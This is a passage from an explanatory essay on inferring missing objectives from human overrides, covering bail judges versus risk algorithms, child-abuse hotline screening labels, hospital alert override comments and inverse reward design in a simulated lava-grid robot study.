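recommend incarceration if (risk of reoffending) − b × (under 23) > threshold

With a threshold of 40% and an allowance b of 15 percentage points for youth, a 20-year-old with a 50% risk would fall below the threshold, but a 40-year-old with the same risk would not. Judges would still see the unadjusted forecast of 50% for both, and lawmakers could debate the size of b.

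Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be similarly reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings, even though prevention is supposed to be the only reason for jailing someone at that stage. If so, earlier studies counted some differences in aims as prediction errors.

### Bail judges compared with the algorithm

The evidence from Angelova and colleagues suggests the opposite. In the city they studied, the law allows bail judges to consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. A judge can therefore justify overriding the software with a better prediction or a different view of acceptable risk, but can't cite the defendant's youth unless it bears on that risk.

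Angelova and colleagues first had to separate those two grounds. Suppose the software would release 85 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases only 70. The judge overrides many recommendations but may agree with the software about which defendants are riskiest. To find out, one can lower the software's threshold until it would also release 70, and then compare misconduct in the two groups:

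effect of the judge's discretion = (misconduct rate among those the judge releases) − (misconduct rate among those the algorithm would release at the same release rate)

A judge who is stricter than the software but ranks defendants in the same order scores zero. A judge who ranks them more accurately than the software scores below zero, and one who ranks them less accurately scores above zero.

The second rate is hard to calculate because the judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would release, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The misconduct rate among similar defendants who went free is an unreliable substitute, since the judge may have had a good reason to jail the others.

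The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone the algorithm would release. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants whose scores are low enough for the algorithm to release them, and 12% of those released miss court or are arrested. A more lenient judge releases 90% of such defendants, and the rate is 13%. Extending the line through these two points gives an estimate of 14% for a judge who released all of them, as the algorithm would. Angelova and colleagues repeated such estimates at many score cutoffs to compare each judge with an equally lenient algorithm.

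The result depends on extending the line correctly, but they obtained similar results when they changed its shape. The results were also similar when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants. Without random assignment, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

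With the full method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

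The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the information available to the original algorithm, much as van Donselaar's rule predicted store managers' changes to orders. The model did better than the less accurate judges, as Bowman's theory predicts. But the better judges did considerably better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they learned something useful from case information the algorithm lacked.

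The other judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but using it often made their decisions worse. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warning signs that pretrial officers had noted. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This did not detectably change misconduct rates. A stable aim that the algorithm omits does not easily explain the reaction, since the earlier case makes the new defendants no more dangerous or blameworthy. It looks more like fear of another crime or of the public reaction to one.

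### If judges have other aims

These results do not by themselves establish that 90% of judges predict badly. A judge who knowingly releases a riskier defendant to serve some other aim raises the misconduct rate just as a judge who misjudges the risk does. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that such a judge could still be said to have done worse by the standard the law sets, but that poor prediction could not be called the only reason.

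They tested for several such aims. To allow for judges who care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, they repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests, and violent arrests, and then with a measure that weighted each kind by its cost to society. The results were similar. This addresses the problem in the example of Ana and Ben, because judges who accepted missed court dates to prevent violence should have done well when the analysis counted only violent arrests.

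They also obtained similar results within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education or seriousness of charge. The comparison by age is relevant to the leniency toward young defendants that Stevenson and Doleac described. Suppose a judge subtracts 15 points from every young defendant's estimated risk. This doesn't change how young defendants rank against each other, so the judge still releases the least risky of them first and should do as well as the algorithm within that group. If the judge still does worse, a general preference for the young cannot be the explanation.

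An aim that varies within these groups could still explain some of the difference. A judge may be lenient with a defendant who looks after small children, or one whose crime seems out of character, and neither factor is determined by age or charge. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a more cautious estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City's bail judges make systematic errors about the risk of misconduct. Rambachan's statistical test allows for judges having private information and differing preferences. The two figures come from different cities and methods, but they are compatible because Rambachan's is a minimum.

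Whether an aim belongs in an algorithm also depends on whether judges may lawfully pursue it. Judges can consider several goals at sentencing, and Angelova and colleagues note that this would make their method difficult to use there. Blame is a legitimate candidate for a missing term in Virginia's sentencing recommendations. At bail hearings in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, however, judges are legally required to set aside leniency based on blame. Anyone who wanted to add it to the bail algorithm would first have to persuade lawmakers, no matter how many overrides favored it.

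### Overrides that never happen

In all of these studies, judges decided after seeing a recommendation, which can change what they are willing to do. A judge who releases someone against the software's advice may face an audit or hostile news coverage if that person commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this effect.

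In the model, jailing a defendant who would have behaved well costs society c₁, and releasing one who goes on to offend or miss court costs c₂. If p is the probability of misconduct, release has an expected cost of p × c₂ and jail has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c₁. Release is the better choice whenever

p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. Now add a personal cost d, which the judge bears only after releasing someone against a recommendation to jail and seeing that person offend. The judge will then release the defendant only if

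p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d)

With d = 4, the limit falls to 12.5%. Suppose the software recommends jail for a defendant, but the judge hears a convincing account of the earlier missed court dates and puts the risk at 20%. Release would be better for society, with an expected cost of 0.6 compared with 0.8 for jail. But for the judge, release has an expected cost of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so the judge jails the defendant. The judge had good private information and the right aim, but the records will contain only a decision that matched the software's recommendation.

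This effect also distorts what one can learn from the overrides that do occur. The judge never releases anyone with a risk above 12.5% against the software's advice. An observer who inferred the judge's values from this limit would conclude that the judge considers a wrongful release seven times as bad as a wrongful jailing, when the judge actually considers it three times as bad. An algorithm that learned its objective from these decisions would treat the judge's fear of blame as concern for public safety.

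The model allows for a similar penalty when a judge jails somebody against a recommendation to release. That penalty is probably smaller in practice, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done. Judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders only authorised longer sentences for people with high scores, yet sentences fell overall after courts adopted it. This is possibly because a low score gave judges some protection if they were lenient and the person reoffended.

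Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides more direct evidence from a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright finds the results consistent with recommendations changing how much a judge stands to lose from certain decisions, beyond any information they provide.

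McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if overriding one kind of recommendation carries a penalty, the software should give that recommendation less often. It could also make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which loses some information but leaves the judge free to use information the software lacks. The same two researchers later tested recommendations designed to complement people's own judgment, in an online experiment where participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* reports that the best design assumed people would follow advice only when they were uncertain. Participants who received it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. Withholding some recommendations also helps researchers study overrides, because it shows what people choose when they have no recommendation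 to override.

### What a child-abuse hotline is trying to prevent

Workers at a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to "screen in", meaning that a social worker will visit the home. Software such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score to help with the decision. The score's objective is narrower than theirs. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that the workers want to know whether a child is at risk, while the deployed models predict whether the authorities will place the child in foster care.

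Removal is an important sign of danger, but many children at risk need a different kind of help. Suppose a parent has relapsed into drug use and a treatment programme would make the home safe. The child stays with the family, so the training data show the same outcome as for a child who was never in danger. A model trained on such records will give the next family like this a low score, and a worker who screens that family in will be overriding the model because of a need it was not trained to predict.

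If a visit reduces the danger and the child can stay at home, the case counts as evidence that no visit was necessary. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this as a form of omitted-payoff bias, because the records leave out the benefit of the visit.

They also warn that if workers adopted the model's narrower criterion, the agency would neglect children it could have helped in other ways, and families might come to see it as an adversary that investigates mainly to take children away.

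A worker may also disagree with the score because of something the caller said. The model works from administrative records about the children and adults in the report and has no access to the call. If the caller describes a child locked out of the house that evening, the worker has a good reason to override a low score, whatever outcome the model is designed to predict. A method for learning from screeners' decisions has to distinguish these cases from those in which the model's objective is too narrow.

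### Learning from decisions on which workers agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed learning from the workers' decisions when the workers consistently agree and from recorded outcomes when they don't. Only one worker handles each call, so nobody can compare two workers' decisions on the same case, and the method has to estimate agreement indirectly.

1. **Predict the workers' decisions.** A first model learns, from past calls, the probability that a worker will screen in a case with a given record.
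2. **Select the near-certain cases.** If the model gives a probability above 95% or below 5%, and its probabilities are accurate on average, then workers have almost always made the same decision about such cases. The 5% margin is adjustable.
3. **Check that the agreement isn't the work of one person.** Someone who always works the night shift may receive most of a certain type of call, and the model would then be predicting that person's habits. For each worker, the method calculates how much the prediction would move if that worker's past decisions counted for slightly more.
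4. **Replace the labels.** A label is the answer that a model learns to predict. In cases that pass both checks, the workers' decision becomes the label. In all other cases, the label is still whether the child was removed.
5. **Train the final model on the new labels.**

The third step uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of a small change in the training data without retraining the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept a case if no worker noticeably influences the prediction. Otherwise, they accept it only if the influence is spread over many workers and is mostly in the same direction.

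To measure the spread, they rank the workers from most to least influential and calculate the average rank, weighted by influence. With four equally influential workers, this is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. If one worker has 90% of the influence and the others have 5%, 3% and 2%, the average is 1.17. As a cautious starting point, they require an average above half the number of workers. That is 2 here, so the second case would keep its original label.

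Three families illustrate how this works. The first has a history of drug abuse, and workers almost always screen in cases like it. The child stayed at home, so the old label was "not removed", but the new one is "screen in". Workers disagree about cases like the second family's, so its label remains whatever happened to the child. They almost never screen in cases like the third family's. No social worker visited that family, so there was no outcome to learn from, and the workers' decision becomes the label.

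Nobody could observe how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and the third family presents the same difficulty. Angelova and colleagues solved it for defendants by using disagreement between judges, since a lenient judge releases some of the people whom a strict one would jail. That approach fails when everyone makes the same decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues use such agreement as information, so their method applies in exactly those cases.

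Requiring near-certainty also accounts for private information. If a decision depended on what the caller said, the first model could not have predicted it with 95% confidence from the administrative record alone, so the case keeps its original label. This makes the method better for finding missing terms than a simple count of overrides, which would include every override based on a call.

An agency can also accept the workers' consistent decisions to investigate and ignore their consistent decisions not to. It might do this if every removal indicates danger but some children in danger are never removed, because the old labels would then be wrong only about some of the children who stayed at home.

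De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on hotline data. They found cases that workers treated as high risk but that a model trained on removals did not identify as high risk, which is evidence that the deployed objective was missing something. The new labels significantly improved precision for these cases, meaning the share of cases a model flags that are of the kind it is meant to find. This improvement in prediction does not establish that children would be safer if a hotline used the new model.

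The new score is also less definite in meaning. A score of 80% used to mean that the authorities would probably remove the child. After the change, it can mean this, or that workers would almost certainly want a visit, or some mixture of the two. In the Virginia example, a separate allowance for youth left the forecast unchanged. The new score combines the forecast and the workers' priorities in a single number, which makes it harder to revise one without the other.

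De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two designs that keep workers' decisions separate from outcomes. The first trains a model of each and uses the model of decisions only in cases where workers agree. The second gives no score in those cases and leaves them to the worker, which avoids the risk that people will treat a matching score as independent confirmation of what they already believed.

### When the experts share a mistake

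The method works only if consistent decisions are closer to the truth than recorded outcomes are. Suppose workers agree on 100 cases out of 1,000. Removal correctly indicates whether the child was at risk in 70 of those 100 and in 800 of the other 900, so the old labels contain 130 errors. Replacing the labels in the 100 cases with the workers' decisions leaves 110 errors if the workers are right about 90 of them, but 140 if they are right about only 60. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove the general form of this result, but the records do not contain the true risk to each child, so nobody can look up how often the workers are right.

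If all the workers wrongly believe that a certain kind of family is dangerous, they will screen in those families as consistently as if the belief were true. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that one cannot tell from the data whether such a shared belief is true or false, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann described.

The method gives some protection against prejudice. A prejudice that makes workers screen in 60% of one group and 40% of another will not enter the new labels, because neither figure is close to certainty. A prejudice held by one worker should fail the test of influence. But a shared bias could still enter the labels if it is strong enough to decide nearly every case of some kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs by comparing how often the model flags members of different groups, though the size of the difference would not prove whether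 the workers were biased.

Recorded outcomes can also be biased, so an agency that relies on them because it distrusts its workers' shared judgment may just be replacing one bias with another. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a health programme that used patients' predicted costs to decide who needed extra care. Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so the software could rank healthier white patients above sicker black ones.

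Decisions not to investigate are the hardest to check. If workers consistently screen in a harmless kind of family, the visits will eventually show that little was wrong, but if they consistently dismiss a dangerous kind, nobody visits, and the new labels train the model to dismiss it too. An agency could send a social worker to a small random sample of the dismissed families before adopting the workers' decisions as labels. The visits would intrude on some families whom everyone believes to be safe, but without them the agency would have no outcomes to test that belief against.

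## Doctors' comments on the hospital alerts they dismiss

The studies of store managers, judges and hotline workers inferred people's reasons from patterns in their decisions. Hospital software often lets a doctor write the reason down. Hospitals use the name clinical decision support, or CDS, for software that advises clinicians as they work, and many of its alerts follow simple rules. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, one rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low:

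if the patient takes digoxin, and the last potassium result is below 3.0 or there is no result from the past 90 days, then suggest a potassium supplement and a new blood test

The software checks these conditions against the patient's electronic record and shows a message when they hold. A rule like this doesn't maximise anything, and its author's aim is only implicit in the conditions, so a missing term will usually be a missing exception.

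A doctor who disagrees with an alert can dismiss it, often by picking a reason from a menu, typing a comment, or both. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. Their most common menu choices were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which sound more like postponing than rejecting the advice. The 98 typed comments were more specific. Some clinicians wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, some that the decision belonged to another doctor, and some that they disagreed with the advice.

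Hospitals have often stored such comments without acting on them. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018) covers 68 faulty alerts from 14 American sites, and only five of those faults were found because someone read the override comments. All five were at Partners, where a student reviewing overrides happened to notice the frustration in some of the comments.

### Sorting 120 rules

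*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) followed up the student's discovery. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules at Partners produced at least one alert. The researchers kept the 120 rules with ten or more override comments, 36,369 comments in all. For each rule, a reviewer read a random sample of 50 comments, or all of them if there were fewer, and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer assessed the findings, and the two settled disagreements by discussion.

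They classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once when its stated conditions were not met. If a rule had never done this but had at least once failed to account for important clinical data in the patient's chart, they classed it as "not broken, but could be improved". They classed the remaining rules as not broken.

Of the 120 rules examined, 62 were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were not broken. The broken and improvable rules together make 75 malfunctioning rules, which is 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of all 282 active rules. The 26.6% is a minimum, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. It doesn't measure how often the alerts were wrong, because a single wrong alert was enough to class a rule as broken.

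### Coding faults, missing facts and missing aims

The digoxin rule had a coding fault. One doctor dismissed its alert with the comment "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". When a laboratory could not measure a sample, the record sometimes held a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, which set off the alert. Staff changed the rule to fire only for a numeric result below 3.0, and alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. The doctors and the rule's author wanted the same thing, but the software carried it out wrongly.

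Another broken rule was meant to recommend a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. Doctors replied "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it under "alpha/beta blocker", a class that the rule did not check. Staff added the class, but they also made several other changes to the rule, so Aaron and colleagues could not measure the effect of this one.

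A third rule reminded doctors to measure the blood level of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Some patients were using cyclosporine eye drops, which do not require the test. The rule worked as written, but it did not check how the patient took the drug, although the chart already included this information. Aaron and colleagues classed the rule as improvable, and staff changed it to exclude eye drops, but the number of alerts did not drop significantly.

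None of these three repairs changed what a rule was for. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer case of a missing aim. It examines comments on an alert at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville that suggested treatment to prevent blood clots, often a blood thinner, for hospital patients who might need it. Doctors who dismissed the alert wrote that some patients were bleeding or had too few platelets, which makes a blood thinner dangerous, and that others were up and walking, which lowers the risk of a clot. Other patients were in hospice care or receiving "comfort measures".

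For a hospice patient, an alert may be right about the risk of a clot, and the treatment might well prevent one. The doctor dismisses the alert because the patient's care is now meant to provide comfort, and repeated injections may not serve that purpose. A rule based only on clots gives comfort no weight. Hospice status could be added to the rule's conditions, but it matters only because the doctor and patient have an aim other than preventing clots.

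The Vanderbilt alert already had a button for recording a permanent reason not to treat, so its designers knew that exceptions existed. The comments show which exceptions the software might recognise automatically. Some doctors also wrote that the patient had refused. An automatic exception would be less useful in those cases, because someone has to offer the treatment before the patient can refuse it.

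At most 12 of the 75 malfunctioning rules at Partners were classed that way because of a missing aim. Sixty-two were classed as broken because they failed to follow their own conditions. The other 13 were classed as improvable, and excluding the cyclosporine reminder leaves 12. Aaron and colleagues do not divide these 12 any further, so the true number could be zero.

Their method would also overlook some missing aims. It would count a rule as not broken if the rule fired as written and used all the relevant data in the chart, even if it recommended something that doctors had good reason not to want. The 45 rules counted as not broken may therefore include some with the wrong aim.

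### Ranking rules by their comments

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first.

The simplest method divided the number of comments on a rule by the number of times it fired. The second ranked rules by the share of their comments that contained anything from a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested irritation. The third was a naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each class. A reviewer marked ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not. If a word is three times as common in the comments worth investigating as in the others, finding it in a new comment triples the odds that the comment is worth investigating. The program multiplies these ratios together, much as the dispatcher's successive vetoes multiplied the odds of a missing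 term. It is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent evidence, which they rarely are.

The table compares the three rankings with a random order. Precision at 20 is the share of the first 20 rules in a ranking that malfunction. AUC (area under the curve) covers the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

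| Ranking | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 | Precision at 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 63% | 63% | 63% | 0.5 |
| Comments per alert | 5 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 30 | 0.487 |
| Irritated words | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 24 of 30 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes | 9 of 10 | 17 of 20 | 26 of 30 | 0.738 |

Counting comments probably did badly because doctors write them for many reasons. At Vanderbilt, comments on a flu vaccine reminder included "patient declined" and "out of season". An alert that works properly can collect many comments like "patient declined". Dividing by the number of alerts may make the ranking worse, since a broken rule often fires far too much. Suppose a broken rule fires 1,000 times and receives 20 comments, ten of them complaints, while a sound rule fires 100 times and receives ten polite explanations. Ranking by comment rate puts the sound rule first,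 at 10% against 2%. Ranking by the share of comments that are irritated puts the broken rule first, at 50% against zero.

Aaron and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the two better methods. They found malfunctions by investigating comments, so a broken rule that nobody complained about would count as sound. For the same reason, a ranking based on comments partly predicts which rules would have prompted an investigation.

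Irritated words are probably a poor guide to missing aims. A doctor whose patient is plainly on carvedilol has reason to be annoyed with the software, but one who writes "comfort measures" is calmly recording a decision. If rules were ranked by irritated words, a rule with many comments like "comfort measures" would fall to the bottom of the list.

Partners dropped the classifier, which required much more work for little practical gain. Comments averaged only 25 characters, and staff found they could read all of them every day. They began receiving a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the irritated ones highlighted.

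### Two hospital groups that read every comment

Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, describe the results of doing this routinely at the Boston group, by then renamed Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt. The two sites collected 623,270 override comments, on about 1.3% of some 47 million alerts. Rubins and colleagues give the period as 30 months, but their dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. Another 2,639 comments came from a feature that let users click on a smiling, neutral or frowning face and send a message directly to the team responsible for the alerts.

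They describe four repairs:

1. One alert warned anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a type of antidepressant that can interact with drugs used in surgery. To take a screenshot for a document, staff had made it fire for every adult, and this version went live by accident. It appeared in 2,042 patient encounters before the team fixed it, within four hours. The normal rate was 1.5 a day. The first reports came through the clickable faces.
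2. Another warned that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker. An override comment pointed out that the patient had. The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from the list once again. After the correction, the alert fired 97% less often.
3. A set of eight alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, drew constant complaints that the patients were not septic. The team decided that the main problem was a lack of explanation, and rewrote the messages to show the vital signs and test results behind each alert. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians seemed to find them better.
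4. An alert told doctors to fill in a patient's "primary team" whenever the field was empty. A user at a small community hospital complained, and the team learned that this hospital did not assign patients to teams at all. With the agreement of its leadership, they turned the alert off there.

The first two were coding faults, and the third was a problem with how the alerts presented their evidence. The fourth comes closest to a fault in the objective, because a completed field was a proxy for keeping track of which team had which patients, and it served no purpose at a hospital without teams. Even so, nobody had to add a new aim. The fall in the number of alerts is good evidence that the repair worked for the first two. Rubins and colleagues offer only clinicians' impressions for the third, and they don't measure whether patients were better off for any of the four.

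They also sorted a random sample of 200 comments, half from the faces and half from overrides. In 19%, the user complained that the alert had fired inappropriately, and in 14% that it had gone to the wrong person. Another 22% described a clinical exception, such as this one about a patient's blood pressure: "Low BPs within normal limits for her". They based the categories on the "Five Rights" of decision support, a checklist that covers an alert's content, recipient, format, delivery channel and timing. The checklist has no item for whether the alert has the right aim, so any comments about aims are probably among the clinical exceptions, along with ordinary facts about patients.

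The work took the Boston team about an hour each working day, plus half an hour for cases that needed a closer look. Frowning faces without a comment didn't help them, because they couldn't tell whether the alert was faulty or the user was annoyed with the software in general. Some comments were no more useful, since a few users typed their passwords into the comment box and others left instructions for colleagues who would never see them.

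### Summaries by a language model

Clinicians at Vanderbilt alone wrote 85,886 override comments in one year. Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, could summarise them. They took 3,919 comments on eight alerts, including the one about blood clots, and asked GPT-4 to group the reasons for rejecting each alert and give examples of each reason. Two physicians also summarised the same comments. Five experts then rated all 24 summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

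The experts gave GPT-4 a higher average score for completeness, 3.4 compared with 2.7 for the physicians, a statistically significant difference. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy, and the experts found no invented reasons in GPT-4's summaries. Accuracy here means that a summary contained nothing absent from the comments, not that it sorted each comment correctly. Several doctors had dismissed the blood-clot alert because the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk. A physician summarizing the comments took this to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic, a mistake GPT-4 avoided.

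GPT-4 grouped comments by reason, so its summary of the blood-clot alert included hospice care, which a search for angry words would probably have missed. But the summaries do not give the number of comments behind each reason, so a hospital could not use them to judge whether comfort care explains half the dismissals or only a handful. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether anyone improved an alert by using a summary. They estimated that summarising a year's comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17 with the version of GPT-4 available in late 2023, so cost is no obstacle. Later models are far more capable, so the study's ratings probably understate what a hospital could get now.

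### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings without much thought after seeing too many of them. If it explains most overrides, few of them are evidence about anyone's aims. Researchers can test this by having experts judge whether each override was clinically appropriate.

According to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*, Nanji and colleagues reviewed 157,483 medication alerts. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of them, and about half of those overrides were appropriate. This rate doesn't justify dismissing overrides in general as carelessness or treating each one as a correction.

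*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Many of these overrides were probably right, because the patient appeared to tolerate the drug.

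Yet the doctors do not seem to have been checking whether the patient had received the drug before. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had and 98.8% when there was no record of it. An override therefore multiplies the odds that the patient had already received the drug by about 1.001, whereas each of the dispatcher's vetoes multiplied the odds of a missing term by eight. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, doctors overrode 98.5% of the alerts. The reasons they selected from the menu do little to explain the overrides, since physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often picked a meaningless one, such as the default.

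Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, and they treat those acceptances as nearly uninformative. By the same reasoning, the dismissals of a doctor who dismisses almost every alert are nearly uninformative too. That doctor's typed comments can still be useful, because they contain details that a reflexive click does not.

Clinicians can also be wrong to dismiss good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a language model warned clinicians about possible errors in the care they had documented. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92% of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinicians'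 decisions justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 284 were among the 805 cases in which clinicians departed from the advice, only 35% of those departures would be justified, and a system that learned its objective from them would learn mostly from mistakes.

Some overrides reflect a real difference in aims but still give the hospital no reason to change the alert. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had stable override rates, and an expert panel concluded that four of these existed to meet regulatory requirements. Nurses overrode one of the four, a prompt to plan for a patient's discharge, 86% of the time. A nurse may reasonably care more about the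 patient in the next bed than about completing the form on schedule. The hospital also has to satisfy its regulators, so it could make the reminder less disruptive but could not simply adopt the nurse's priorities.

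## A simulated robot whose designer forgot lava

A doctor who dismisses an alert can type a reason, but a robot's designer usually leaves only a reward function, which doesn't show what the designer forgot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied how much a robot could still infer from the function about what it omits. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect lava, so her reward function gives it no penalty. When the robot later meets lava on its way to a target, it drives straight into it.

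Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants rather than a definition of it. Alice picked weights that produced good routes on the maps she had in mind, so they are good evidence of her preferences about dirt and grass but provide none about terrain missing from those maps.

### Reading a reward function in context

Inverse reward design starts from a formula for how likely a designer is to write a particular reward function:

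P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

- **w\*** is the set of weights that expresses what the designer really wants.
- **w̃** is the set of weights the designer wrote down, which is a proxy for w\*.
- **M̃** is the training map, the situation the designer had in mind.
- **ξ** is a route, and **φ(ξ)** lists its features, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. Their weighted sum, w\* · φ(ξ), is the route's true value.
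- **E** is the average over the routes the robot would take on M̃ if it followed w̃.
- **β** is the designer's skill. At zero, the designer picks weights at random, and at high values almost always picks the best ones.
- **∝** means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total for all the reward functions the designer could have written turns the result into a probability.

Under this formula, a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to routes on the training map that are good by the designer's true standards. Bayes' rule, used earlier to update the odds on the dispatcher's vetoes, then gives the probability of each possible w\*, given the reward function the designer wrote.

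Suppose that Alice's reward function leads the robot across 8 cells of dirt and 2 of grass on the training map. If the true weights are −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and some unknown number w for lava, the route's true value is

(−1 × 8) + (−3 × 2) + (w × 0) = −14

The last term is zero because the map has no lava. It would be zero for any route on that map, and so for any reward function Alice could have written. The likelihood is the same whether w is 0, −10 or +10, so Alice's function doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava (unless those beliefs tied lava to dirt or grass). By contrast, a designer who preferred grass would be unlikely to write weights that lead to 8 cells of dirt and 2 of grass. A robot that takes the function literally treats the missing penalty as a weight of exactly zero.

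The full calculation is slow because the division requires planning routes for every alternative reward function. In one of the paper's approximations, the program works out how the robot would behave on the training map under Alice's function, then learns from that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. The researchers generated the reward functions themselves, so no human designers took part.

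In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but its training included no lava. This is like the delivery planner whose map already marks schools and which lacks only a weight for them.

Another version gave the robot two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor classed lava as grass and the other classed it as the target. A reward function that relied on the second sensor would send the robot into the lava to collect the reward for reaching the target. Inverse reward design treats a function that relies on the first sensor as equally likely, because both functions would have produced the same behaviour in training. The cautious robot therefore headed for cells that both sensors classed as the target.

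The last two versions removed the lava feature, as on a map that doesn't record schools. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and their typical values depended on the terrain. The simulated designer meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and could link these rewards to the numbers in two ways. The designer could use examples of the three familiar terrains to fit a formula that predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers, or train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then put weights on the labels.

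Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written function literally. They avoided it reliably when the terrain types were separate features, and did about as well when the reward came directly from the 50 numbers. Lava produced unusual combinations of those numbers, and some weightings that fitted the training maps equally well would have penalised them. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it had to give lava one of three wrong labels, and on most maps it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

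So the method can work without a feature called "lava" as long as some weighting of the available features would penalise lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the robot recorded terrain only as colour values, because no simple weighting of red, green and blue would match what Alice wants. The true objective would then lie outside the hypothesis space, a problem that also affects robots learning from physical corrections.

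### Planning for the worst case

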